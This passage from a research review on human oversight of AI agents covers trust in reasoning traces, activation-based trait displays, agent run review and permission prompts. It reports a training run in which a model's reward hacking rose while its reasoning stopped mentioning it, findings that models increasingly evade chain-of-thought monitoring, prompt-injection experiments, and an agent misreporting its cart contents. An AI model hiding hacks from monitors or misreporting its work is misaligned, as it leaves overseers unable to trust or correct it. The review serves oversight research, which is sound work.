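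Effects are in standard deviations. Both kinds of reasoning text raised enjoyment by 0.45, and each additional standard deviation of enjoyment was associated with 0.15 more overestimation, so the indirect effect through enjoyment was about 0.07 (0.45 × 0.15). For the full trace, the indirect effect through trust was about 0.02 (0.26 × 0.09) and was not significant. The full trace's remaining effect on overestimation, 0.25, did not pass through enjoyment or trust.

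Enjoyment therefore accounts for about a fifth of the full trace's effect on overestimation, which is roughly one-seventh of a problem out of ten. Even that share is uncertain because people rated their enjoyment after the task, and thinking they had done well may have made them enjoy it more. An interaction can also be exciting without being easy to follow.

People who saw the full trace estimated on average that they had solved 7.9 problems out of 10, the same as people who saw only the answer. The people with the trace overestimated by more because they solved fewer problems and didn't notice. This is another difficulty for the idea that fluent text inflates people's sense of their own performance, since those who read the trace should then have given higher estimates.

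The idea that smooth text discourages scrutiny has better support. Park and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "obvious" in another. People reported an error in 50% of the hedged texts, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Tone made no significant difference to their trust or their agreement with the verdict, so an experiment that measured only those would have missed the effect. However, the percentages appear to include texts without errors, so part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms.

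After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When participants found a full trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and, by a rough calculation, rejected only about one in six of the wrong answers. When they found it unhelpful, they rejected about three in four. Their overall accuracy was 56% with the traces they found helpful and 67% with the others. This pattern fits the fluency account, but the study didn't assign people to clear or confusing traces. Problems with confusing traces may have differed in other ways, and the model was wrong on slightly more of them.

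A competing explanation is that people who already agree with the model's verdict examine its reasoning less closely. In Park and colleagues' experiment, agreement correlated strongly with trust (0.82), and people who agreed more reported fewer errors (−0.29). Among people shown flawed reasoning, those who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.1, almost the same as people who read intact reasoning, while those who reported an error gave an average of 2.0.

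The causation behind these correlations could run in either direction. People who agree with a verdict may read less carefully, but people who find a contradiction may also stop agreeing. The second possibility is quite plausible because participants answered the question about errors first, and Park and colleagues say that their results do not show that agreement reduces attention. Researchers could test this better by asking people for their own verdict before showing them the model's, then comparing how many errors they find when the two match and when they differ. Any effect of agreement is probably stronger for the moral questions used here than it would be for calculus problems, because most people already have opinions about moral questions.

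The length of the reasoning text is a poor explanation for misplaced confidence. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, summaries raised trust as much as full traces did, and Schröppel's much longer format produced no more trust than the ordinary one. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more answers with the full trace than with the summary (65% against 59%), but they also judged slightly more answers correctly.

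Long traces may reduce accuracy more than they raise confidence. The full-trace group in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment scored lowest, and about 10% of the group complained that the text was long or confusing, or said they had shortened it. One participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". But workload ratings did not differ between the groups, so most people either didn't find the long text tiring or didn't read much of it. None of these experiments varied only the length of the same model's trace. Fernandes and colleagues propose doing this, and also comparing confident with hedged wording.

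None of the six experiments included a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no information, so the presence of text alone may have caused the higher trust that Fernandes and colleagues observed.

Fernandes and colleagues think interfaces should ask users for their own reasoning while the model is still working. Without being asked, 21% of participants with full traces and 29% of those with summaries said they reached their own answer and then compared it with the model's. The button that hid the model's answer was meant to encourage this habit, but the group with the button solved the fewest problems. Asking users directly for their answer might work better than giving them a pause to form one, but the experiment did not test this.

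## Reading a model's activations when its words may mislead

Readers can spot a contradiction in a model's reasoning text, but they can't see a reason the model never wrote down. Suppose the agent in the school-trip story ticked "state resident" because that gave the lowest total, but wrote in its trace only that the school was probably local. Every sentence in the trace could be true, and the teacher might agree with all of it and still not know why the agent ticked the box.

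A reasoning trace is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what produced the model's behaviour. Even a careful reader may not notice, because the trace's argument may have no gaps.

### Shortcuts that the text stops mentioning

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results.

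| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who searched the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so the text was still of some use.

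The figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes another comparison from the report. In a similar run where the reasoning was not visible (presumably to whatever assigned the penalty), talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

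Reasoning text may become less informative even without such a penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better base models could do more without writing it out, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In OpenAI's earlier tests, reasoning models struggled to control this text, even when told that someone was monitoring it.

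The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, sees a similar trend. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over the reasoning they do write. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that help monitors are weakening faster than they expected.

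Reasoning text can still be useful to a monitor. In almost every setting in an earlier OpenAI evaluation, monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. But the monitors in this kind of research are often language models that can read the full text, and a user who sees only a summary has less information.

### When asking for reasons changes the action

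Reasoning text can leave things out and still influence what the agent does. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested this influence with prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in material the agent will read. The researchers chose cases where the same agent sometimes followed the hidden instruction and sometimes ignored it. They then kept the first part of a reasoning trace and had the agent rewrite the rest.

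They measured how much of the variation in the outcome the kept opening explained. Suppose an agent follows the instruction in half of its runs, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance rises to 80% after some openings and falls to 20% after others, so the remaining variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The openings therefore explain 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 36% of the variation.

| Reasoning kept | Qwen3-8B, banking tasks | Qwen3-8B, messaging tasks | Qwen3-14B, banking tasks |
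|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| First 50% | 55% | 48% | 32% |
| First 70% | 62% | 65% | 66% |

The decision formed gradually as the agent wrote, so the text was not just an account of a choice it had already made. However, each column covers only 32 to 39 situations, and in all of them the agent could decide either way. In situations where an agent always does the same thing, it may decide before it starts writing.

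If a model's written reasoning affects its decision, asking for that reasoning can change the decision. Mendi and Bent (2026) showed this in *Why2Speak* with an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, can run with its reasoning on or off.

| Model | Reasoning | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
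|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 99% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 23% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the decision alone | Off | 28% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the decision alone | On | 62% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not requested | 47% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | Requested | 73% | 19% |

Reasoning made the original Qwen3-8B interrupt much less, but it made GPT-5.1 interrupt more. The version trained to decide directly made the best decisions of the three, and it gave no reasons that a reader could inspect. When Mendi and Bent switched its reasoning back on, its decisions got worse. The figures for missed opportunities are rough, since the published rates imply only 38 such moments for Qwen3-8B and apparently 16 for GPT-5.1.

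If one group in an interface experiment sees an agent that reasons and the other sees an agent that doesn't, the two groups may be judging different behaviour. A fair comparison would have the agent reason for both groups and hide the reasoning text from one.

It is also hard to test whether the text is faithful. One method is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the decision changes. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, this often changed the decision, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. Disrupting the format was enough to push the model back towards speaking all the time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning partly reversed this shift, so Mendi and Bent conclude that the content has a modest effect on the decision.

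They also tried rewarding a model during training when its decisions depended on its reasoning. The model then named the correct kind of reason for speaking in 47% of cases, up from 38%. Yet its decisions depended no more on the content of the reasoning than before, so a model's explanations can fit the conversation better without describing more accurately how the model decides.

### From contrasting prompts to a score

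*ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, distinguishes explanations an agent gives in words from explanations obtained by inspecting its network. Karny and colleagues used the second kind for their display. They argue that a model can decide to go along with a user's bias without saying so, and that a program that reads only the reply could miss this decision.

Their chatbot runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion parameters and openly available weights. For each of six traits, they find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. For empathy, the steps are:

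1. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes five pairs of contrasting instructions. One instruction asks for compassion and care, while its opposite asks for detachment and a focus on facts. Claude also writes 40 questions, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job.
2. Llama answers every question under every instruction, which gives 400 replies. A third model scores how much empathy each reply shows, and the researchers discard replies that didn't follow the instruction.
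3. A program averages Llama's activations over each remaining reply. It then calculates one average for all the empathetic replies and another for all the unempathetic ones.
4. Subtracting the unempathetic average from the empathetic one gives the trait vector, v.

During a conversation, the program takes the activations a at the last token of the user's message, just before the reply begins. The score is:

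s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

The dot product a · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. ‖v‖² is the dot product of v with itself.

This example uses two numbers in place of the thousands in real activations. Suppose the empathetic replies average (5, 3) and the unempathetic ones (1, 0), so v is (4, 3) and ‖v‖² is 16 + 9 = 25. If the activations before the next reply are (2, 4), then a · v is 8 + 12 = 20, and dividing by 25 gives a score of 0.8. If they are (−2, 1), the score is −0.2. Adding a vector at right angles to v, such as (−3, 4), does not change the score.

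A raw score of 0.8 might be high for empathy but ordinary for toxicity. The researchers therefore simulated conversations designed to push each trait to its extremes and rescaled the scores by the highest and lowest values they found. If the highest empathy score was 1.6, the display would show 0.8 as 50% "empathetic". Negative scores appear under the opposite label, "unempathetic".

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write 100 new sets of instructions per trait, ten for each level from 1 to 10. For every trait, the scores rose with the requested level, and a straight line accounted for at least 90% of their variation. Three people, one of them an author, rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average.

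This is good evidence that the scores respond to instructions, though it probably overstates the effect a little. The researchers used the same data to choose which layer of the network to read, and half of the questions came from the set they had used to build the vectors. More importantly, the ratings covered the instructions given to Llama, not the replies it wrote.

A second check used simulated user messages designed to bring out each trait. Those for empathy raised the ordinary assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but those for sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The check can't show whether the messages drew little sycophancy from Llama or the score is insensitive to it.

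### The sunburst and the drift panel

The main chart, called a sunburst, has two rings. The inner ring groups the traits by colour: green for desirable ones such as "empathetic", red for potentially harmful ones such as "toxic", and grey for neutral ones such as "sophisticated". In the outer ring, each trait has a wedge that extends further as its score rises. Opposite traits mirror each other across the chart.

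The sunburst shows only one moment, so a drift panel below it plots the history of a single trait. "Honest" might be on one side and "sycophantic" on the other, with a dot between them for each turn of the conversation and the newest at the bottom. Clicking a dot brings back the sunburst for that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that preceded the change.

With twelve labels on the chart, users could easily miss a change. After each turn, the program finds the trait whose score changed most, shows a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" under the user's message, and makes the matching parts of the display pulse. For example, someone who wrote that they had been feeling lonely might see the "romantic" score rise before the chatbot answered.

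The same three researchers had earlier built a static version, described in *Neural Transparency* (2025), which drew a sunburst chart from the instructions users had written for their own chatbots. Users misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, which suggested that people need help predicting how their instructions will affect a chatbot.

### An experiment with 246 people

Karny and colleagues then tested whether the displays brought people's judgements closer to the scores. Everyone had two sessions with a chatbot, the first without a display. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

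- The control group (81 people) saw a list of the traits and their definitions.
- The static group (85 people) also saw a sunburst, which the program drew from the chatbot's instructions and never updated.
- The dynamic group (80 people) saw a sunburst that changed at every turn, with the drift panel and the cues.

Each person talked to a conventional assistant in one session and a role-playing character in the other. The character had instructions to be bold and independent and to play any role the user proposed. In each session, participants read the chatbot's instructions, predicted its six traits on scales from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes, and predicted the traits again. The two display groups could see the sunburst during the second set of predictions.

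After converting the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, the researchers calculated each person's error:

error = √[(1/6) Σ (rating − score)²]

The sum runs over the six traits. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and 1.4 on the sixth has an error of 0.6, the same as someone who is off by 0.6 on all six.

Without a display, people predicted poorly. In the first session, their average error was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character. Ten minutes of conversation didn't help, and their later ratings missed the chatbot's average score by 0.64 and 0.69. Karny and colleagues don't report the error for someone who left every slider at zero, so it is hard to say how bad these results are.

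The second session produced these differences, in standard deviations:

| Rating | Compared with | Either display against none | Dynamic against static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Starting score | −0.49 | Both groups saw the same chart |
| After the chat | Starting score | −0.34 | Not significant |
| After the chat | Final score | −0.35 | Not significant |
| After the chat | Average score | −0.36 | −0.32 |

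The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average errors divided by the typical spread among people. They are negative because errors were smaller with the display or, in the last column, with the dynamic display. A d of −0.36 is a modest effect. If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time.

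The main measure was the comparison with the average score, because people were supposed to rate the whole conversation. Both differences in that row were significant (p = 0.008 for any display and p = 0.037 for dynamic against static). Predictions improved more, but people had the chart in front of them as they answered, so this mostly shows that they could read it.

Displays helped more with the role-playing character than with the assistant (p = 0.024). Karny and colleagues suggest that the character was harder to judge because its scores changed more from turn to turn. That may be part of the reason, but in their simulations one message moved the character's scores only slightly more than the assistant's (0.25 versus 0.23 on average).

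The control group also became more confident. Their ratings of how well they could predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), and their trust rose by 0.27 (p = 0.014). Neither rating rose in the groups with displays. Karny and colleagues infer that the displays temper overconfidence. This is plausible, but a barely significant increase in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differed.

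People in the dynamic group said they checked the display more often than the static group did (d = 0.68) and found it more innovative but less clear. Individual accounts suggest how it helped those who used it. One participant expected an empathetic assistant, then watched which questions about politics and retirement savings changed the score sharply, and lowered their empathy rating from +0.4 to −0.4, close to the chatbot's average of −0.46.

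The static chart could mislead once the conversation had moved on. One person relied on it and rated the assistant mildly sycophantic, although the assistant's score had stayed near the "honest" end for most of the chat. Another saw some empathy on the chart but found the replies "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and trusted the replies. The empathy score, which this person couldn't see, had fallen sharply after a question about retirement accounts. Karny and colleagues chose these two people because their errors were unusually high or low, so they aren't typical users.

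### What the smaller errors mean

Karny and colleagues scored participants against the same numbers that the display showed. They argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to combine readings from the whole conversation. Everyone also chatted for the same ten minutes, so extra time can't explain the results. But a person could average the dots on the drift panel without learning anything about why the chatbot behaves as it does, and participants never had to make predictions about a new conversation after the display was removed.

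One participant glanced at the dynamic display but preferred to judge the chatbot by its words, and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score from the chatbot's activations was negative on every turn, so the rating counted as a very large error. Yet Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, so the participant may have been right about the chatbot's behaviour, though not about its activations. The study didn't have independent readers rate the conversations, which could have helped settle this.

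The scale's zero point adds to the doubt, because the formula measures from the point where all activations are zero, not from the midpoint between empathetic and unempathetic replies. In the two-number example, the average unempathetic reply, (1, 0), scores +0.16, so the display would label it slightly empathetic. The validation wouldn't have revealed this shift, because raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change how well a straight line fits. People with a display could learn where the scale places an ordinary reply, while the control group had to guess, and this alone might explain some of the improvement.

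Mendi and Bent's work suggests also comparing a probe with a program that reads only the conversation. Before their model started reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted its decision with a score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The text-only program scored 0.63. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.98, but that may partly reflect the text the model had just written. Karny and colleagues' study has no text-only comparison, so it can't show how much the activations add to what a program could infer from the chat.

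A score can predict behaviour without identifying its cause. Karny and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that such directions influence what a model does. Unlike the sunburst, TalkTuner, the dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates about its user, has a control that lets people test for this influence. In Chen and colleagues' example, a user pins the gender estimate to "male", which sets the model's confidence to 100%, and the chatbot writes its answer again. If the answer changes, the user has direct evidence that the estimate affects it.

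It also shows a model's traits instead of its reasons. During the aquarium purchase, a sunburst might have shown the agent as honest, respectful and rather robotic, all of which could be true. The teacher could not have learned from any of the six traits that the agent had guessed where the pupils lived. A display for agents would need to measure that kind of choice, and its designers would have to know in advance which choices to look for. Karny and colleagues propose a version that monitors agents over long tasks, but they tested only chatbots, in ten-minute conversations with one fairly small model, and the vectors they found apply only to that model.

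Users would also have to trust whoever supplies the readings. Karny and colleagues warn that a chatbot provider could understate sycophancy on the display to make its answers seem more factual. Even an honest provider could make the readings unreliable by training a model to produce good scores, much as Google's accidental penalty changed what its model wrote. Mendi and Bent kept activation probes out of their training rewards to avoid this problem.

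## Reviewing an agent's run and approving its actions

An agent that opens pages and fills in forms leaves a record of actions, which a user can compare with what it says. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven agents that operate websites and programs through ordinary buttons and menus. The paper treats explaining the agent's activities and giving the user control as separate parts of the design. Both are involved when a user reviews a finished run and when the agent asks permission to act.

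### What the agent records

Magentic-UI, a browser agent, records its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Other agents lay out similar records differently. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried nine agents for *When Should Users Check?* and found three common layouts. Some agents list the steps and link each to a screenshot, some place the agent's activity or reasoning over the screenshots with a slider to move through them, and some only replay the screenshots.

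In the first of three studies of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many people looked at the final answer first and opened the details only if something seemed wrong. For the school trip, a reviewer might notice an oddly low total, open the summary of the ticket search, find the action that set the price and check the screenshot from that moment. The eight people in an early study by Zhou and colleagues, who had to explain how they located errors, mostly read the history from beginning to end instead. When they found the faulty step, they corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there.

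Starting from the answer is quicker, but it depends on the answer looking wrong. The teacher's total looked fine.

### Errors missed in the full record

The first Magentic-UI study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Leaving out attempts that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in:

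- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

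One participant noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium prices and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the record was too long, repetitive or hard to understand.

This study had no comparison interface, and its failure rates combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to catch them. It shows that many errors can remain even when people have a full record, but not that fewer would remain with a shorter one.

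### Three shorter views

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three ways of condensing the record:

- **Flowchart:** boxes show the main actions and arrows show their order.
- **Citation:** a short paragraph justifies the answer, and its underlined phrases open the supporting screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist shows which requirements the answer meets, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

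The researchers wrote all three by hand from real runs and highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots. They then ran another 12 sessions, eight of them with people from the first study. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They had the full record available beside the condensed view. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

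| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Users did best with the specification but also took longest with it. They went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so the extra reading may explain some of the advantage. Each view also had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have had easier errors.

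People ranked the full record last on average when asked which display they liked best. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put the full record first.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. Six of the 12 gave this kind of reason. One wrote that they believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

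A sensible process is good evidence that the agent's plan was sound, but weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. A flowchart of the school trip might read "open the aquarium's website, find the ticket prices, multiply by the number of visitors, report the total". The teacher would have followed the same steps. But the flowchart would not show that the agent mistakenly ticked "state resident" while finding the ticket prices.

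Users do catch some errors by comparing the agent's process with their own. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child, as the task required. A flowchart makes a missing step like this easy to see, but a badly done step looks the same as one done properly.

The evidence on the screen could mislead people too. Four participants gave the visible supporting material as part of their reason for accepting a wrong answer, and some had not opened all the screenshots. In the third study, people often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

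Participants also used the agent's process to find mistakes, so hiding it isn't clearly a solution. Some felt lost with the specification because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

### A checklist linked to the record

The researchers therefore linked the specification to the full record for the third study. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the record to the relevant text and screenshot.

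Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

| | Ordinary record | Linked checklist | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
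| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the checklist did not help them catch more errors overall. The difference arose because people accepted two more right answers with the checklist than with the ordinary record.

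People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, although the interval includes zero. This is the most encouraging result, and it fits participants' reports that they found their way around more easily.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one (3.6 against 5.0), and they could have treated that doubt as a reason to look again. With the checklist, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.8 and 4.7). Each figure for accepted wrong answers is based on only 11 judgements, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

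The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so requirements it wrongly reported as met got a green tick. One participant complained that a tick made the system look completely certain. A checklist filled in by someone who knew which requirements had been met would avoid these errors, but people who delegate a task don't have one.

The setting may also have hidden a benefit. Participants had about five minutes per answer and free use of a browser, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, where a quick way to check might matter more.

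### Looking things up in a long run

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer improvement, but on a different task. Its interface shows a run as an activity feed, a timeline of how the time was spent, a stream of terminal commands and a technical log. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two research runs, using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard with the same kinds of information for the other.

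| | Existing dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 80% | 93% |
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.031) and time (p = 0.023) were both significant, though a score of 50% on the dashboard contributed to the accuracy gap. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

The questions were about facts in the record, such as which files the agent produced or how long it spent on each part, and came with directions on where to look. Nobody had to decide whether the agent had done the work properly. The teacher could correctly answer a question like "Which residency box did the agent tick?" without wondering whether it was the right one. Faster lookup should help people who already suspect a problem, but it may do little for those who don't.

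AgentGUI also includes an automatic reviewer, a language model that splits the task into criteria and checks each against the record and the files. Such a reviewer could one day replace the handmade checklists in the Magentic-UI studies. In a test with small models, one round of review raised the share of completed work from 44% to 78% for the model that gained most. But the scoring program checked only that the required files existed, not that their contents were right.

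*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for much longer records. In the study, an agent investigated questions submitted by 14 researchers. Each run lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Atlas shows the run as a tree of decisions, including directions the agent set aside, and can arrange the items as a table, a timeline or a graph of how they relate. Each researcher reviewed one run with Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer. Both interfaces included the full log.

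The median rating for how well people could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window (p = 0.0002). Median workload was lower with Atlas, at 8.8 compared with 12.0 on a 20-point scale. Participants said rejected directions were practically invisible in the log, even though it contained them.

These results are ratings, and Suh and colleagues did not test whether people understood the decisions correctly. Every participant felt more confident about what to do next, but this is hard to interpret because another interface raised confidence in wrong answers. One participant said both interfaces were equally useful for judging whether the findings addressed the research question. Atlas also took time to learn, and three people preferred the chat window for keeping track of where they were.

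### Checking partway through

All these designs leave the review until the agent has finished. If the agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30, the remaining 25 steps may be wasted. Asking the user to check every step would prevent that, but would take most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Zhou and colleagues calculate when people should check an agent's work during a run. They use a model to estimate the time people will spend confirming steps, diagnosing and correcting errors, and redoing work, then choose the checkpoints with the shortest expected total. In a test with 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

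The best schedule for checkpoints depends on how often the agent fails. Zhou and colleagues describe the agents they worked with as highly error-prone, and a more reliable agent would need fewer interruptions. A checkpoint saves time only if the user recognises the error when it appears. In the third Magentic-UI study, people missed almost half of the wrong answers even though they could see every step.

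### Reviewing the plan first

The plan is the first part of an agent's run that a user can review. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of review with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, and three of the plans had flaws. It then turned each main step into an action in a simulated environment.

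The researchers divided people into four groups. One group let the agent plan and act alone, one could edit the plan, one approved or corrected each action, and one did both. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan. The trust figures below combine the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, because people in those groups all judged the same text.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result: agent alone | Edited plan | Approved actions | Did both |
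|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 96% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 85% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the good ones, 87% of the time, so reading the plan did not help them tell the two apart. He et al. had expected editing plans to make people more critical, but it did not improve how well their trust matched the plan's quality.

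A plan can look sensible and still fail, as it did in the currency task. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but few people with editing tools got the right result, even though a tutorial had explained the limit.

However, trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable. The credit card plan fell short of the researchers' standard but worked 78% of the time when the agent acted alone. People were asked whether the plan could produce a correct outcome, so many of those who said yes had some grounds for their answer.

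Editing also made good plans worse. Their scores fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and significantly fewer results on the alarm task were correct. People who could edit plans seem to have felt that they should, and 104 of 121 changed at least one.

For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was good, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users couldn't have discovered this by working on the plan. Approving actions one at a time raised the success rate significantly, from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of people still ended up with the wrong trip.

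Across all six tasks, user involvement did not significantly change the share of correct results, which ranged from 47% to 56%, but it increased cognitive load. It may be better to invite users to edit a plan only when it is likely to be faulty, though an agent that could reliably detect its faulty plans could often fix them too.

### Approving an action

Many agents also ask for permission before taking a consequential action. In principle, users have the most control at this point because the action hasn't happened yet, but in practice they see a lot of these requests.

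For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. They paid more attention to unexpected requests and to those that would write or delete files.

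Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, a coding agent. Most requests from a good coding agent probably deserve approval, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell harmless requests from unsafe ones that look harmless alone but break a restriction because of something earlier in the run. Suppose the teacher has told the agent that the coach company may know how many pupils are coming, but not their names. The agent then asks to send "trip.csv" to the company. The recipient and file name are fine, but the agent made the file from the class list.

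The researchers compared four displays, each with 20 unpaid volunteers. The teacher might see:

- **Conventional prompt:** "Send the trip file to the coach company?"
- **Exact action:** the tool, the file and the address that the agent will use.
- **Detailed log:** the exact action, the teacher's original restriction and every earlier event in order.
- **Consequences:** the same facts as the log, with a statement above the buttons such as "This file was built from the class list. Sending it would transfer it to the coach company." Links open the events behind the statement.

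The fourth display does not label the action as a violation, so the teacher still has to compare the consequence with the restriction. Each volunteer decided on six harmless and six unsafe requests. The d′ (sensitivity) values are rough calculations from the published rates.

| | Conventional prompt | Exact action | Detailed log | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
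| Harmless requests refused | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Approximate d′ | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57% | 68% | 77% | 82% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 23 seconds | 39 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Workload rating | 27 | 32 | 44 | 43 |
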